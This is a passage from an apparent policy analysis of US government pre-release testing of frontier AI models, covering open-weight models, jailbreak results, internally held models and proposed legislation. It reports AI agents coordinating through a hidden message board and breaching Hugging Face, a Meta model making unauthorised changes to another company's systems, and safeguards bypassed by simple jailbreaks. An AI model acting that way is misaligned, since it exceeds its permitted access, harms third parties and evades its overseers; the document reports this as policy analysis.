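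There is the least reason to keep **the procedure** secret. Knowing a deadline or which office is responsible would not help anyone break into a power station. Officials do have reason to withhold where they store unreleased models, and perhaps who the trusted partners are, because a list of organisations with early access to a strong hacking model would be useful to thieves. Bot Mutiny finds that 28 of the 30 records the government refused to release in October identify such partners, drawn from the companies' confidential customer lists. That reason does not apply to the framework itself, and officials could black out any sensitive details in its seven pages and release the rest.

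## What is missed when only the top models are tested

Even if officials published the whole procedure, most models would reach customers without a review. This matters only if some of them are harmful. The August framework grew out of an order about hacking, excludes open-weight models, and seems likely to pass over companies a few months behind the leaders. It also depends on a planned release, so a model that a company keeps for its own use may never be reviewed.

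### Why the framework leaves out open-weight models

The August framework covers only closed models. According to Axios, it also says that nothing in it restricts open models once their developers have released them. That clause alone would not prevent officials from examining an open-weight model before its release, but the framework's definition of covered models excludes open-weight models altogether.

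The administration wants American open models to spread. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said on 4 August that he wanted to make them "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". Nextgov reports that the administration favors open models because they can lower costs, support academic research, and let companies and governments use AI without sending sensitive data to an outside provider. The AI Action Plan adds that they could become global standards. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suspects that officials fear a few closed companies dominating AI more than they fear Chinese competition.

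The framework is also impractical for Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, because it depends on developers' cooperation and a Chinese company has little to gain from pleasing the US government. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy described it to Axios as "a pre-release cooperation mechanism". Officials have considered other tools for Chinese models, including liability rules for American companies that host them and the Entity List, which would bar Americans from accessing them without a licence.

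Hoefer's explanation doesn't cover American developers of open-weight models, who could cooperate as easily as OpenAI does. They are excluded in order to promote open models, but officials have not said why a voluntary review would hinder that.

CAISI does test open-weight models after release, and it kept publishing on Chinese ones while its other public reports were on hold. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, and CAISI published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 17 September. These tests can be quick. Z.ai released the earlier GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI finished assessing it 22 days later.

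### How far open models trail

If the best open-weight models are well behind the best closed ones, officials can learn what open-weight models will later be able to do by testing the closed ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the lag at about eight months in April 2026. CAISI ran the model on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The answers to two of the nine were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained its model on them.

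CAISI combined the results by estimating each model's ability with the same kind of curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each field counts equally, and every 200 points on the resulting scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task where DeepSeek's model has an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI found that the American model closest in ability to DeepSeek's was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

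The gap was also wide in hacking. GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent of the 285 difficult security puzzles in CAISI's main hacking benchmark, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 46 per cent. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score at 32 per cent from a subset of the puzzles.

DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks suggested a lag of only two months. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern, with a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably the better guide.

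Later measurements of hacking ability found a shorter lag. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), used two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

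In the most recent estimate, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the cyber ability of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI had found in May that the best open models since January trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

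| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| NIST, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

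These figures come from different tests and different models, so they don't show a clear trend. But they suggest that if the lag between closed and open models holds, anyone will be able to download a model roughly as good at hacking as today's best closed model by the middle of 2027. The lag may not hold after a sudden advance. AISI warned that its result was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

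GLM-5.3 came at least part of the way to matching Mythos Preview within five months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai said on 14 August it would hold back the model's parameters for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete attacks by itself. The security firm Irregular was more restrained, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open model but still behind the leading closed ones. If Epoch AI's lag is counted back from the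 August announcement, GLM-5.3 matches the frontier of January or February, shortly before Mythos.

### Why safeguards fail after an open release

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests, screen what users ask with a classifier, watch for suspicious accounts, and withdraw the model if these safeguards fail. All of these measures except the refusal training depend on the developer's own servers. Someone who has downloaded the parameters can leave out the classifier, and has no account for the developer to close. The refusal training remains in the downloaded model, but AISI explains that users who hold the parameters can often undo it easily. They can then pass on the altered copy.

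In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but asking again a few times was enough to get it to comply. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. None of these techniques worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tried. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models, but added that users who run a model themselves can get round its safeguards.

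A test after release can therefore warn people about an open-weight model without making the model safer. When Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic deployed a new classifier within three weeks. Z.ai could publish an improved GLM-5.3, but it couldn't recall the copies people already had.

Officials can use test results to get software fixed, but attackers can learn from the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release. This weakens the argument that reviewing the strongest model protects people against weaker ones, because a weaker model can work out the flaw once the fix is public.

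Supporters of concentrating tests on the top models can answer that reviews of closed models give defenders time to prepare. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before comparable models reached attackers. Defenders can also use open models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems in July.

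This is a good answer as long as open models trail closed ones. It would fail if an open-weight model took the lead in some kind of hacking, because no closed model would have revealed the danger first. Reviewing that model before release would then be worth more than reviewing any closed model, because its release could not be undone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used its two-week delay for a safety evaluation with vetted security partners, which suggests that such a review is feasible. American developers could presumably do the same with CAISI.

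### Developers a few months behind

Some closed models will also fall outside the framework because their makers trail the leaders, sometimes only slightly. On Epoch AI's index, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April 2026, almost the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was two months older. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 in July 2025, level with a model OpenAI had released that April. The margins of error are several points wide, but these companies were clearly not years behind.

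People familiar with the framework expected that Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. In August, Nolan relayed a report in The Information that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside company's systems during a hacking test. Irregular, which ran the test, had mistakenly given the model internet access. The model then found a vulnerability in the other company's service and made unauthorised changes. The break-in doesn't show how well defended the target was, but it shows that a model from outside the three companies most likely to face a review can cause real trouble.

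A less capable model can be more dangerous than a leading one if its safeguards are weaker. In a hypothetical case, the leading company's model completes 60 per cent of the attacks it attempts, and its safeguards stop 99 per cent of requests for an attack. A rival's model completes only 30 per cent of its attempts, but its safeguards stop only 60 per cent of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, the leading company's model would attempt 10 attacks and complete 6, while the rival's would attempt 400 and complete 120. Nobody seems to have published a fair comparison of American companies' safeguards, but the results for GLM-5.3 and Claude differ by at least as much as those in this example.

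Supporters of concentration can reasonably expect the rival's 30 per cent to fall over time for software that people update promptly, since defenders learned about those attacks when officials reviewed the leader's model. But findings about one company's safeguards hardly apply to another's, so testers are likely to be surprised more by an unreviewed company's safeguards than by its model's abilities. They can learn a good deal about those safeguards in much less than 30 days.

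The smaller companies that Nolan describes, most of which were not at the August briefings, worry more about losing customers to "government-approved" closed models. That label would be misleading, because the order sets no passing standard, but a bank choosing a supplier may not know that. Trusted partners also get covered models first, which could give the models' developers an early chance to win those partners as customers.

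No public evidence shows that customers have switched for this reason. Nolan also notes that companies trying to catch up have the advantage of facing fewer regulatory obstacles. A small developer that skips the 30 days can release a month earlier than a covered rival and avoids the cost of preparing. For many small developers, this may be worth more than a review. Their complaint is strongest when they want a review and can't find out whether they are allowed one, because officials could answer that question without running any tests.

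### Dangers other than hacking

Because the order's benchmark measures only hacking, a model that helped people plan physical attacks might never meet its threshold.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, investigated this kind of danger in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 November, describes a covert test of four of the most widely used chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators tried to get each one to help plan an attack that would cause mass casualties or economic harm. They then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were feasible.

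All four chatbots produced feasible plans, each in less than 12 hours. Every chatbot's safeguards activated at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. GAO was concerned that the chatbots could assemble existing information in hours, when the same work would otherwise take weeks or months.

Four attempts by trained investigators can't show how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. Giving the same task to people with only a search engine would help show how much the chatbots added. But the test is strong evidence that the safeguards on these products could fail. The products came from leading companies, so a lower threshold would not have solved the problem. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all have testing agreements with CAISI. It mattered more whether anyone was testing the safeguards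 on the products people use against this kind of request.

The best reply is that the order is only part of the government's testing. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an account of CAISI's May agreements, says the tests cover biosecurity and chemical weapons as well as cybersecurity. Specialists come from the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, among others. The models that are best at hacking also tend to be strong at science, so a hacking threshold will also cover many of the models that worry biologists.

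That reply works for general-purpose models from the five companies with agreements. A specialised biology model from another developer could fall outside both the order and the agreements. President Biden's order had set a separate, much lower compute threshold for such models. Even for the five companies, only a hacking result leads to the current order's 30-day review and early release to trusted partners.

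In the GAO test, getting a plan out of a chatbot took less than half a day, although checking the plan took longer. CAISI could run many tests like this in the staff time that one full review takes, and would probably find different problems.

### Models used only inside a company

The order ties the government's 30 days to a planned release, so a company that plans no release has no obvious date on which to offer the government its model, however capable the model is. Meanwhile, the company's employees and automated agents may be using the model every day.

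This gap has grown. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and some staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

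The break-in at Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point. OpenAI's security researchers traced it to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model struggled with their assigned security tasks. According to a conference account that Nolan relays, the agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, which gradually became a kind of message board where they shared partly built attacks and divided up the work. In July an OpenAI agent breached part of Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI had loosened the model's safeguards for the test, much as government testers do. The harm to Hugging Face therefore came from OpenAI's own testing, without any customer misusing a released product.

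Keeping a model internal does remove some dangers, because far fewer people have access and criminals can't use it unless they steal it. The order also lets a developer ask about a model under development, so a company could volunteer one without planning a release. Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes share what such models find. They told the government about the weaknesses in internet cryptography while the models that found them were still unreleased.

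All of this depends on the company coming forward, and the August advice to submit models close to release makes that less likely. If reviews become slow or unpredictable, companies will also have more reason to keep their best models in-house and use them for research and coding without waiting for a review.

This gap should most trouble people who favour concentrating on the most capable models, because they argue that dangerous abilities appear first in the strongest systems, and by late 2026 those systems were internal. To review an internal system usefully, testers would also have to examine things that benchmarks barely measure: how the company prevents theft, what its agents can access, and whether anyone would notice an agent leaving its test environment.

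### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

American bank supervision shows what can happen when oversight concentrates on the largest cases. Before 2018, banks with at least $50 billion in assets automatically faced enhanced supervision. Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion that year. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion, but in 2019 it chose to apply only some of them. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and the bank failed the next day.

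That April, the Federal Reserve published its own review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have needed enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. By the review's estimate, the bank would have been about 9 per cent short of that requirement in December 2022 and 17 per cent short in February 2023. Barr concluded that the changes after 2018 had lowered standards and encouraged supervisors to be less assertive.

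Barr attributed the bank's failure only partly to the higher threshold. He also blamed its managers, as well as supervisors who saw problems but did not get them fixed. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Reviewing more AI models would have the same weakness if developers could ignore the results, and the August framework is voluntary.

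The bank's growth is a closer parallel. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, from $71 billion to $211 billion, and supervision was slow to catch up. An AI developer outside the framework could likewise become important before officials changed their list. But no easily measured number indicates how much harm an AI model could do as directly as a bank's size indicates how much its customers could lose.

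Supervisors also watched Silicon Valley Bank continuously, even while it was below the threshold, whereas an AI model outside the framework may get no government attention at all. After the bank failed, the government could limit the damage by guaranteeing every deposit within days. It has no comparable way to contain a dangerous open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

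## Arrangements that could serve both aims

Many of the models that are not reviewed now would need only a brief review, and many developers who want certainty would accept an early answer. Several proposals rely on this. Some could start under the current executive order, while others need funding or a new law from Congress.

### A public screen before a classified test

De Mooy suggests that officials keep their hacking tests classified but publish a simpler measure, such as training compute, so that developers know whether to expect testing. The Institute for Law & AI supports the same combination. Its comments on a California policy report called compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and capability evaluations a promising complement. Under this arrangement, testers would spend a few days running classified tasks on each model above the public threshold, then fully review only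 the models that did well.

Suppose developers finish 20 models in one quarter and five of them are dangerous. Each model above the screening threshold gets a short classified test, which takes two tester-weeks (two people for one week). Models that do well on it are flagged for a full review, which takes 20 tester-weeks (five people for four weeks). The short test flags every dangerous model it is used on, but also one in three of the harmless ones.

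| Models above the screen | Dangerous models missed | Full reviews | Tester-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 92 |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 140 |
| 14 | 0 | 8 | 188 |
| 20 (no screen) | 0 | 10 | 240 |

In the second row, ten short tests take 20 tester-weeks. The four dangerous models and two of the six harmless ones go on to full reviews, which take another 120 tester-weeks.

If CAISI's cyber and frontier assessment teams have ten people, they can supply 130 tester-weeks a quarter, which is enough for the highest screen but slightly too few for the next. Each of the first two steps down the table requires 48 more tester-weeks and catches one more dangerous model, while the last step requires 52 more and catches no others. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 a year for each technical employee, 48 tester-weeks cost about $320,000, which is cheap if the model caught could do even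 a few million dollars of damage.

A more accurate short test would also reduce the total work, even if it took longer. Suppose testers spent four tester-weeks instead of two on the short test for each of the 14 models above the screen, but wrongly flagged one harmless model instead of three. The total would fall from 188 tester-weeks to 176.

Developers below the screen would know before training that they faced no review. Those above it would be much less certain, because if ten models were above the screen, six would get full reviews and four wouldn't. In the earlier example, where preparing for a review cost $5 million, a company should prepare if it thinks the chance of being reviewed is above one in eight. All ten developers would therefore prepare, and four would spend a total of $20 million preparing for reviews that didn't happen. The government's testers would cost less than $1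 million for the quarter. A low screen is therefore cheap for the government but expensive for developers, who have good reason to lobby for a high one.

Without a screen, testers could run short tests on all 20 models in 40 tester-weeks, leaving time for full reviews of the four highest scorers. That would probably be a better use of their time than a screen that lets through six models, but no developer could predict whether its model would be among the four, and all 20 developers would have to hand over their models. The public screen is mainly a concession to developers, and it would leave dangerous models below the threshold untested.

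De Mooy would reduce that drawback by adding other triggers to the screen, such as a major change to a model after its main training run, a release with open weights, or a serious incident. She also wants officials to be able to update the criteria. Each added trigger would catch some models that a screen based on compute alone would miss, but would make the screen a little harder for developers to apply.

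### A published number and a power to designate

The European Union's AI Act sets a published compute threshold and lets officials apply the same rules to models below it. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that its model will cross it. According to the Act's preamble, companies allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

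With its notification, the developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute total. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays covered. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include benchmark results and the number of business users. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. The Commission publishes a list of the covered models.

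The notification would help American testers as well as developers. The hypothetical company that trains a model from 4 January to 30 April would have to notify officials by 18 January, more than three months before finishing the model. An agency that received such notices from every leading developer could anticipate a busy quarter and borrow staff for it. Companies could give the NSA this information under the present order, though it only lets them ask about a model.

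The EU AI Act lets developers rebut a classification only in exceptional cases. But a European developer at least knows which threshold its model crossed or which criteria the Commission applied, so it can respond to the specific basis for the decision.

The EU's compute threshold, like any other, doesn't help testers choose among the leading models. The EU also leaves most testing to developers and doesn't require a government review before release. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could stop a dangerous model from spreading further, but they don't give hospitals and banks the head start that Executive Order 14409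 tries to provide.

### Early answers that bind the agency

The ruling that developers can already request would be much more useful if it came by a fixed date and they could rely on it. American tax law has a model for this. A taxpayer can describe a planned transaction to the Internal Revenue Service and ask how the agency will tax it. If the agency later changes its position, it normally won't apply the change to a taxpayer who described the facts accurately and acted on the ruling.

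In an NSA version, the developer would describe the planned training and send the results of hacking tests on a partly trained model. Within 14 days, the agency would answer that the model is covered, that it isn't, or that it is too early to tell. A finding that the model isn't covered would hold for six months, even if the threshold fell in the meantime, provided the final model matched the description. The company in the example could ask on 1 April and have its answer by 15 April, four days before it must start work on a secure environment and hacking tests.

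The agency would sometimes commit itself to a wrong decision, but it could limit the damage by making its decisions conditional. A decision not to test a model might lapse if the final version's success rate on the developer's own hacking tasks was more than ten percentage points higher than the partly trained version's. The agency would depend on the developer to report these scores honestly, although it could check them once the model was on sale.

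A more practical danger is that officials will usually answer "too early to tell", because they will be blamed for wrongly clearing a dangerous model but probably not for being evasive. The agency could publish how often it gives each answer, without naming companies, so that Congress would notice if it nearly always avoided the question.

A promise from the NSA also wouldn't stop the Commerce Department from using export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June. The president could tell both agencies to honour early rulings, but developers couldn't enforce them in court without a new statute.

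### A deadline with release as the default

De Mooy applies similar reasoning to the end of a review. She points out that the GPT-5.6 release did not establish when the review period starts, what justifies extending it, or what happens when it runs out. She would set a maximum period, after which the developer could release the model.

Officials would have to end each review by letting the release proceed, attaching conditions, limiting who gets the model, delaying the release for a set time to gather more evidence, or restricting it under a named law. They would give written reasons for each decision, and the developer could appeal to another government body. De Mooy also wants annual public figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

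This would take little formal authority from the government, since a company can already release its model after 30 days, or without any review. But officials could no longer keep a company waiting without saying why, and they would have to decide in advance which findings justify a delay. Anthropic and the administration couldn't agree on that in June.

Default release works worst when several models arrive together, which is why Khan preferred a limited extension over the similar rule in OpenAI's plan. The government could base such an extension on the results of the short classified test. A model that did poorly could be released on day 30 regardless of the queue. If testers hadn't finished with a model that did well, the government could extend its review once, by up to 14 days. With ten models above the screen, at most six could have their reviews extended, and every developer would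 know that the review could last no more than 44 days.

### Borrowing testers from research centres

In the 20-model example, catching all five dangerous models takes 188 tester-weeks, or about 15 people working for a quarter. CAISI would need to add five people to the ten assumed, which would cost about $1.75 million a year. A bigger budget could easily cover that, but new testers also need security clearances and a secure place to work.

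Under Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon would name some federally funded research centres as outside assessors. Liu's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, a federal programme in which assessors check the security of cloud services before agencies authorise them.

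If each of these four centres supplied a team of five, they could complete twelve full reviews a quarter. The five companies with CAISI agreements might need about eleven. The staff would cost about $7 million a year at the Institute for Progress's rate, and perhaps more at the centres' own prices. Liu accepts that an extra assessor adds time and expense but considers this manageable.

The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from AI developers. But they depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so a centre might hesitate to tell the NSA's director that the agency's benchmark was badly designed. The director couldn't quietly ignore technical criticisms that the centres also sent to CAISI or a congressional committee.

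Liu's plan would help the government test more models, but the developers' uncleared engineers still couldn't see the classified results.

### Private evaluators

Private evaluators can pay higher salaries than the government and expand without waiting for Congress to approve a budget. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require each of the largest developers to hire a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The evaluator would have continuing access to the company's unredacted records. If the evaluator concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

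The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes several protections against weak evaluators. An applicant for an evaluator's licence would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. It could later lose the licence if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. It could keep the licence if it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This last rule is sensible because it rewards an evaluator for recording the problems it finds.

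The developer would still choose its evaluator and pay it. There are so few frontier developers that an evaluator might have only two equal clients, and it would lose half its income if one left. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would let evaluators certify themselves. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports a warning from Charlie Bullock of LawAI that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". Licences should reduce the pressure to be lenient but can't remove it. It might be better for developers to pay into a common fund and for the Commerce Department to assign the evaluators.

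Khan questions whether a new private industry is worth building for about five laboratories, since a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. Her argument is strongest for tests of dangerous capabilities, because private staff without clearances cannot use the NSA's benchmark and may know little about the weapons or secret networks that worry officials.

Checks of safeguards and company security are better suited to private evaluators, because each developer needs its own checks and much of the work requires no classified information. If private evaluators did this work, the government's specialists would have more time to test models for hacking and weapons capabilities.

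### Proposals for a federal law

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the 269-page draft would block state regulation of AI development for three years. It proposed disclosure rules, independent audits and security testing for models above its compute threshold, and also covered the workforce and international standards. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The sponsors had released the draft to attract comments, as LawAI explained, and then introduced the narrower bill.

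Anthropic has produced two other proposals. Its draft bill circulated privately in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill | Amodei's outline |
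|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with heavier duties for larger companies | Probably the developers in Anthropic's June framework | Frontier developers, including their internal models |
| Who tests | Private evaluators with a licence | Private evaluators that register with the Commerce Department | Government agencies, licensed outsiders, or both |
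| What the government can do | Suspend or restrict a model for limited periods | Ask a federal court to block a model | Block releases, internal use and training |
| Status in early December | Introduced in the House, with no sign of a vote | Under revision | An essay, with no bill text |

**The FRONTIER Act** would give developers much of the notice they want. Every company that trains a model above the compute threshold would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks. A company would count as "large" if, over three years, it earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large companies would also need a published safety framework and an annual audit. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a licensed evaluator. A company's finance department could work out which requirements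 applied well before a model was ready.

The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation, with at least 180 days' notice, but it could not lower them. This gives developers predictable rules, but it makes the thresholds less reliable over time for deciding which models to test. As training becomes more efficient, a new company could build a dangerous model that falls below the thresholds, and only Congress could lower them to cover it.

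The bill offers a better way to handle disputes like June's over Fable 5. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order restricting a model for 45 days, or a final order for 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. The developer would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could also demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. These orders would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

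Anthropic would probably have preferred this to a 90-minute ultimatum, but it might still have lost. One of its main arguments was that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable. The bill excludes risks from information that is already public, but only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model", so its availability from other AI models would not be enough. Anthropic could still have argued that Fable did not contribute materially to a risk of 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which is the bill's standard for a catastrophe.

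The Center for American Progress wants a temporary power of this kind, with compulsory disclosure and court review. Its proposal would go further by letting Congress override a restriction and by applying the same protections whatever law the government used. Those protections would then extend to export controls imposed for reasons other than imminent catastrophe, which the FRONTIER Act might not cover.

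The bill does not require the NSA or CAISI to test anything before release, so it would leave open how the government uses its own specialists. If only a classified test could reveal a hacking danger, the Secretary might never learn of it from a private evaluator. Congress could connect the two systems by letting a classified result trigger the same hearing and time limits.

**Anthropic's draft bill** would make it much harder to block a model. The government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Hashim adds that the Commerce Department would have to make its case in federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider the harm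 that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

The draft also wouldn't let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe. It would override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could set stronger rules. Developers would know for years which rules applied to them, but the government could do very little with a test result during that time. Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security and on models that escape their controls, though.

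Anthropic says the draft represents the framework it published in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But Khan says that framework would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that failed their tests, which sounds considerably stronger than the draft. After the backlash, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

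**Amodei's outline** goes much further than his company's draft. He wants compulsory testing for risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, among others. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release, but only through "a well-defined administrative process". Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. Companies would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.

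The commentator Michael Parekh, in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, describes this as close to a licence to train. He also reports that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. A qualified agency would decide whether a company's safeguards were good enough for a model's abilities. In June, Amodei had suggested a compute threshold for compulsory audits (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Capability thresholds would track danger more closely, but they would bring back the uncertainty that developers complain about, since nobody can fully measure a model's abilities before training it. Amodei's proposal relies more on fair procedure than on a predictable number.

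His outline deals best with models that companies keep for their own use, because a risk assessment would be due when training or internal use begins. But if each of the 20 models in the example needed checks at the start of training, before internal use and before release, the agency would have 60 checks to do instead of 20. Even at two tester-weeks each, those would take 120 of the 130 tester-weeks available. The embedded evaluators could do some of them, but the agency would still need a way to choose which results to examine closely.

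### Prospects in Congress

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee on 23 July. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing AI agents. The bill doesn't appear to have advanced since then. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

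Democrats will control both houses from January, and their Senate leaders have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful because she thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing. Even under a quick timetable, the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules. So developers will probably have to rely on the voluntary framework, and whatever early answers they can get from officials, for most of 2027.

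### The charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's involvement makes all of this harder to pass. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks complained that Anthropic's lobbying hurt start-ups. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's latest outline has also had a "chilly reception" outside his company.

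Safety advocates make nearly the opposite complaint about the October draft, that it would restrain Anthropic too little. Both criticisms could be right, since a leading company might welcome rules that are expensive to follow but rarely stop a release. If preparing for a review cost $5 million, it would take a tenth of the annual revenue of a company that earned $50 million, but only a thousandth for one that earned $5 billion.

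The FRONTIER Act largely avoids hurting start-ups, because its most expensive duties apply only to the biggest companies. Its licences also make it harder for those companies to hire a lenient evaluator. The charge that regulation favours established companies is harder to dismiss for Amodei's outline, because a new company would eventually need approval too, and the leading companies would already have embedded evaluators and years of experience with the agency. However, a power to block training would first affect Anthropic and its main competitors, so it is not an obvious way for Anthropic to seek an advantage.

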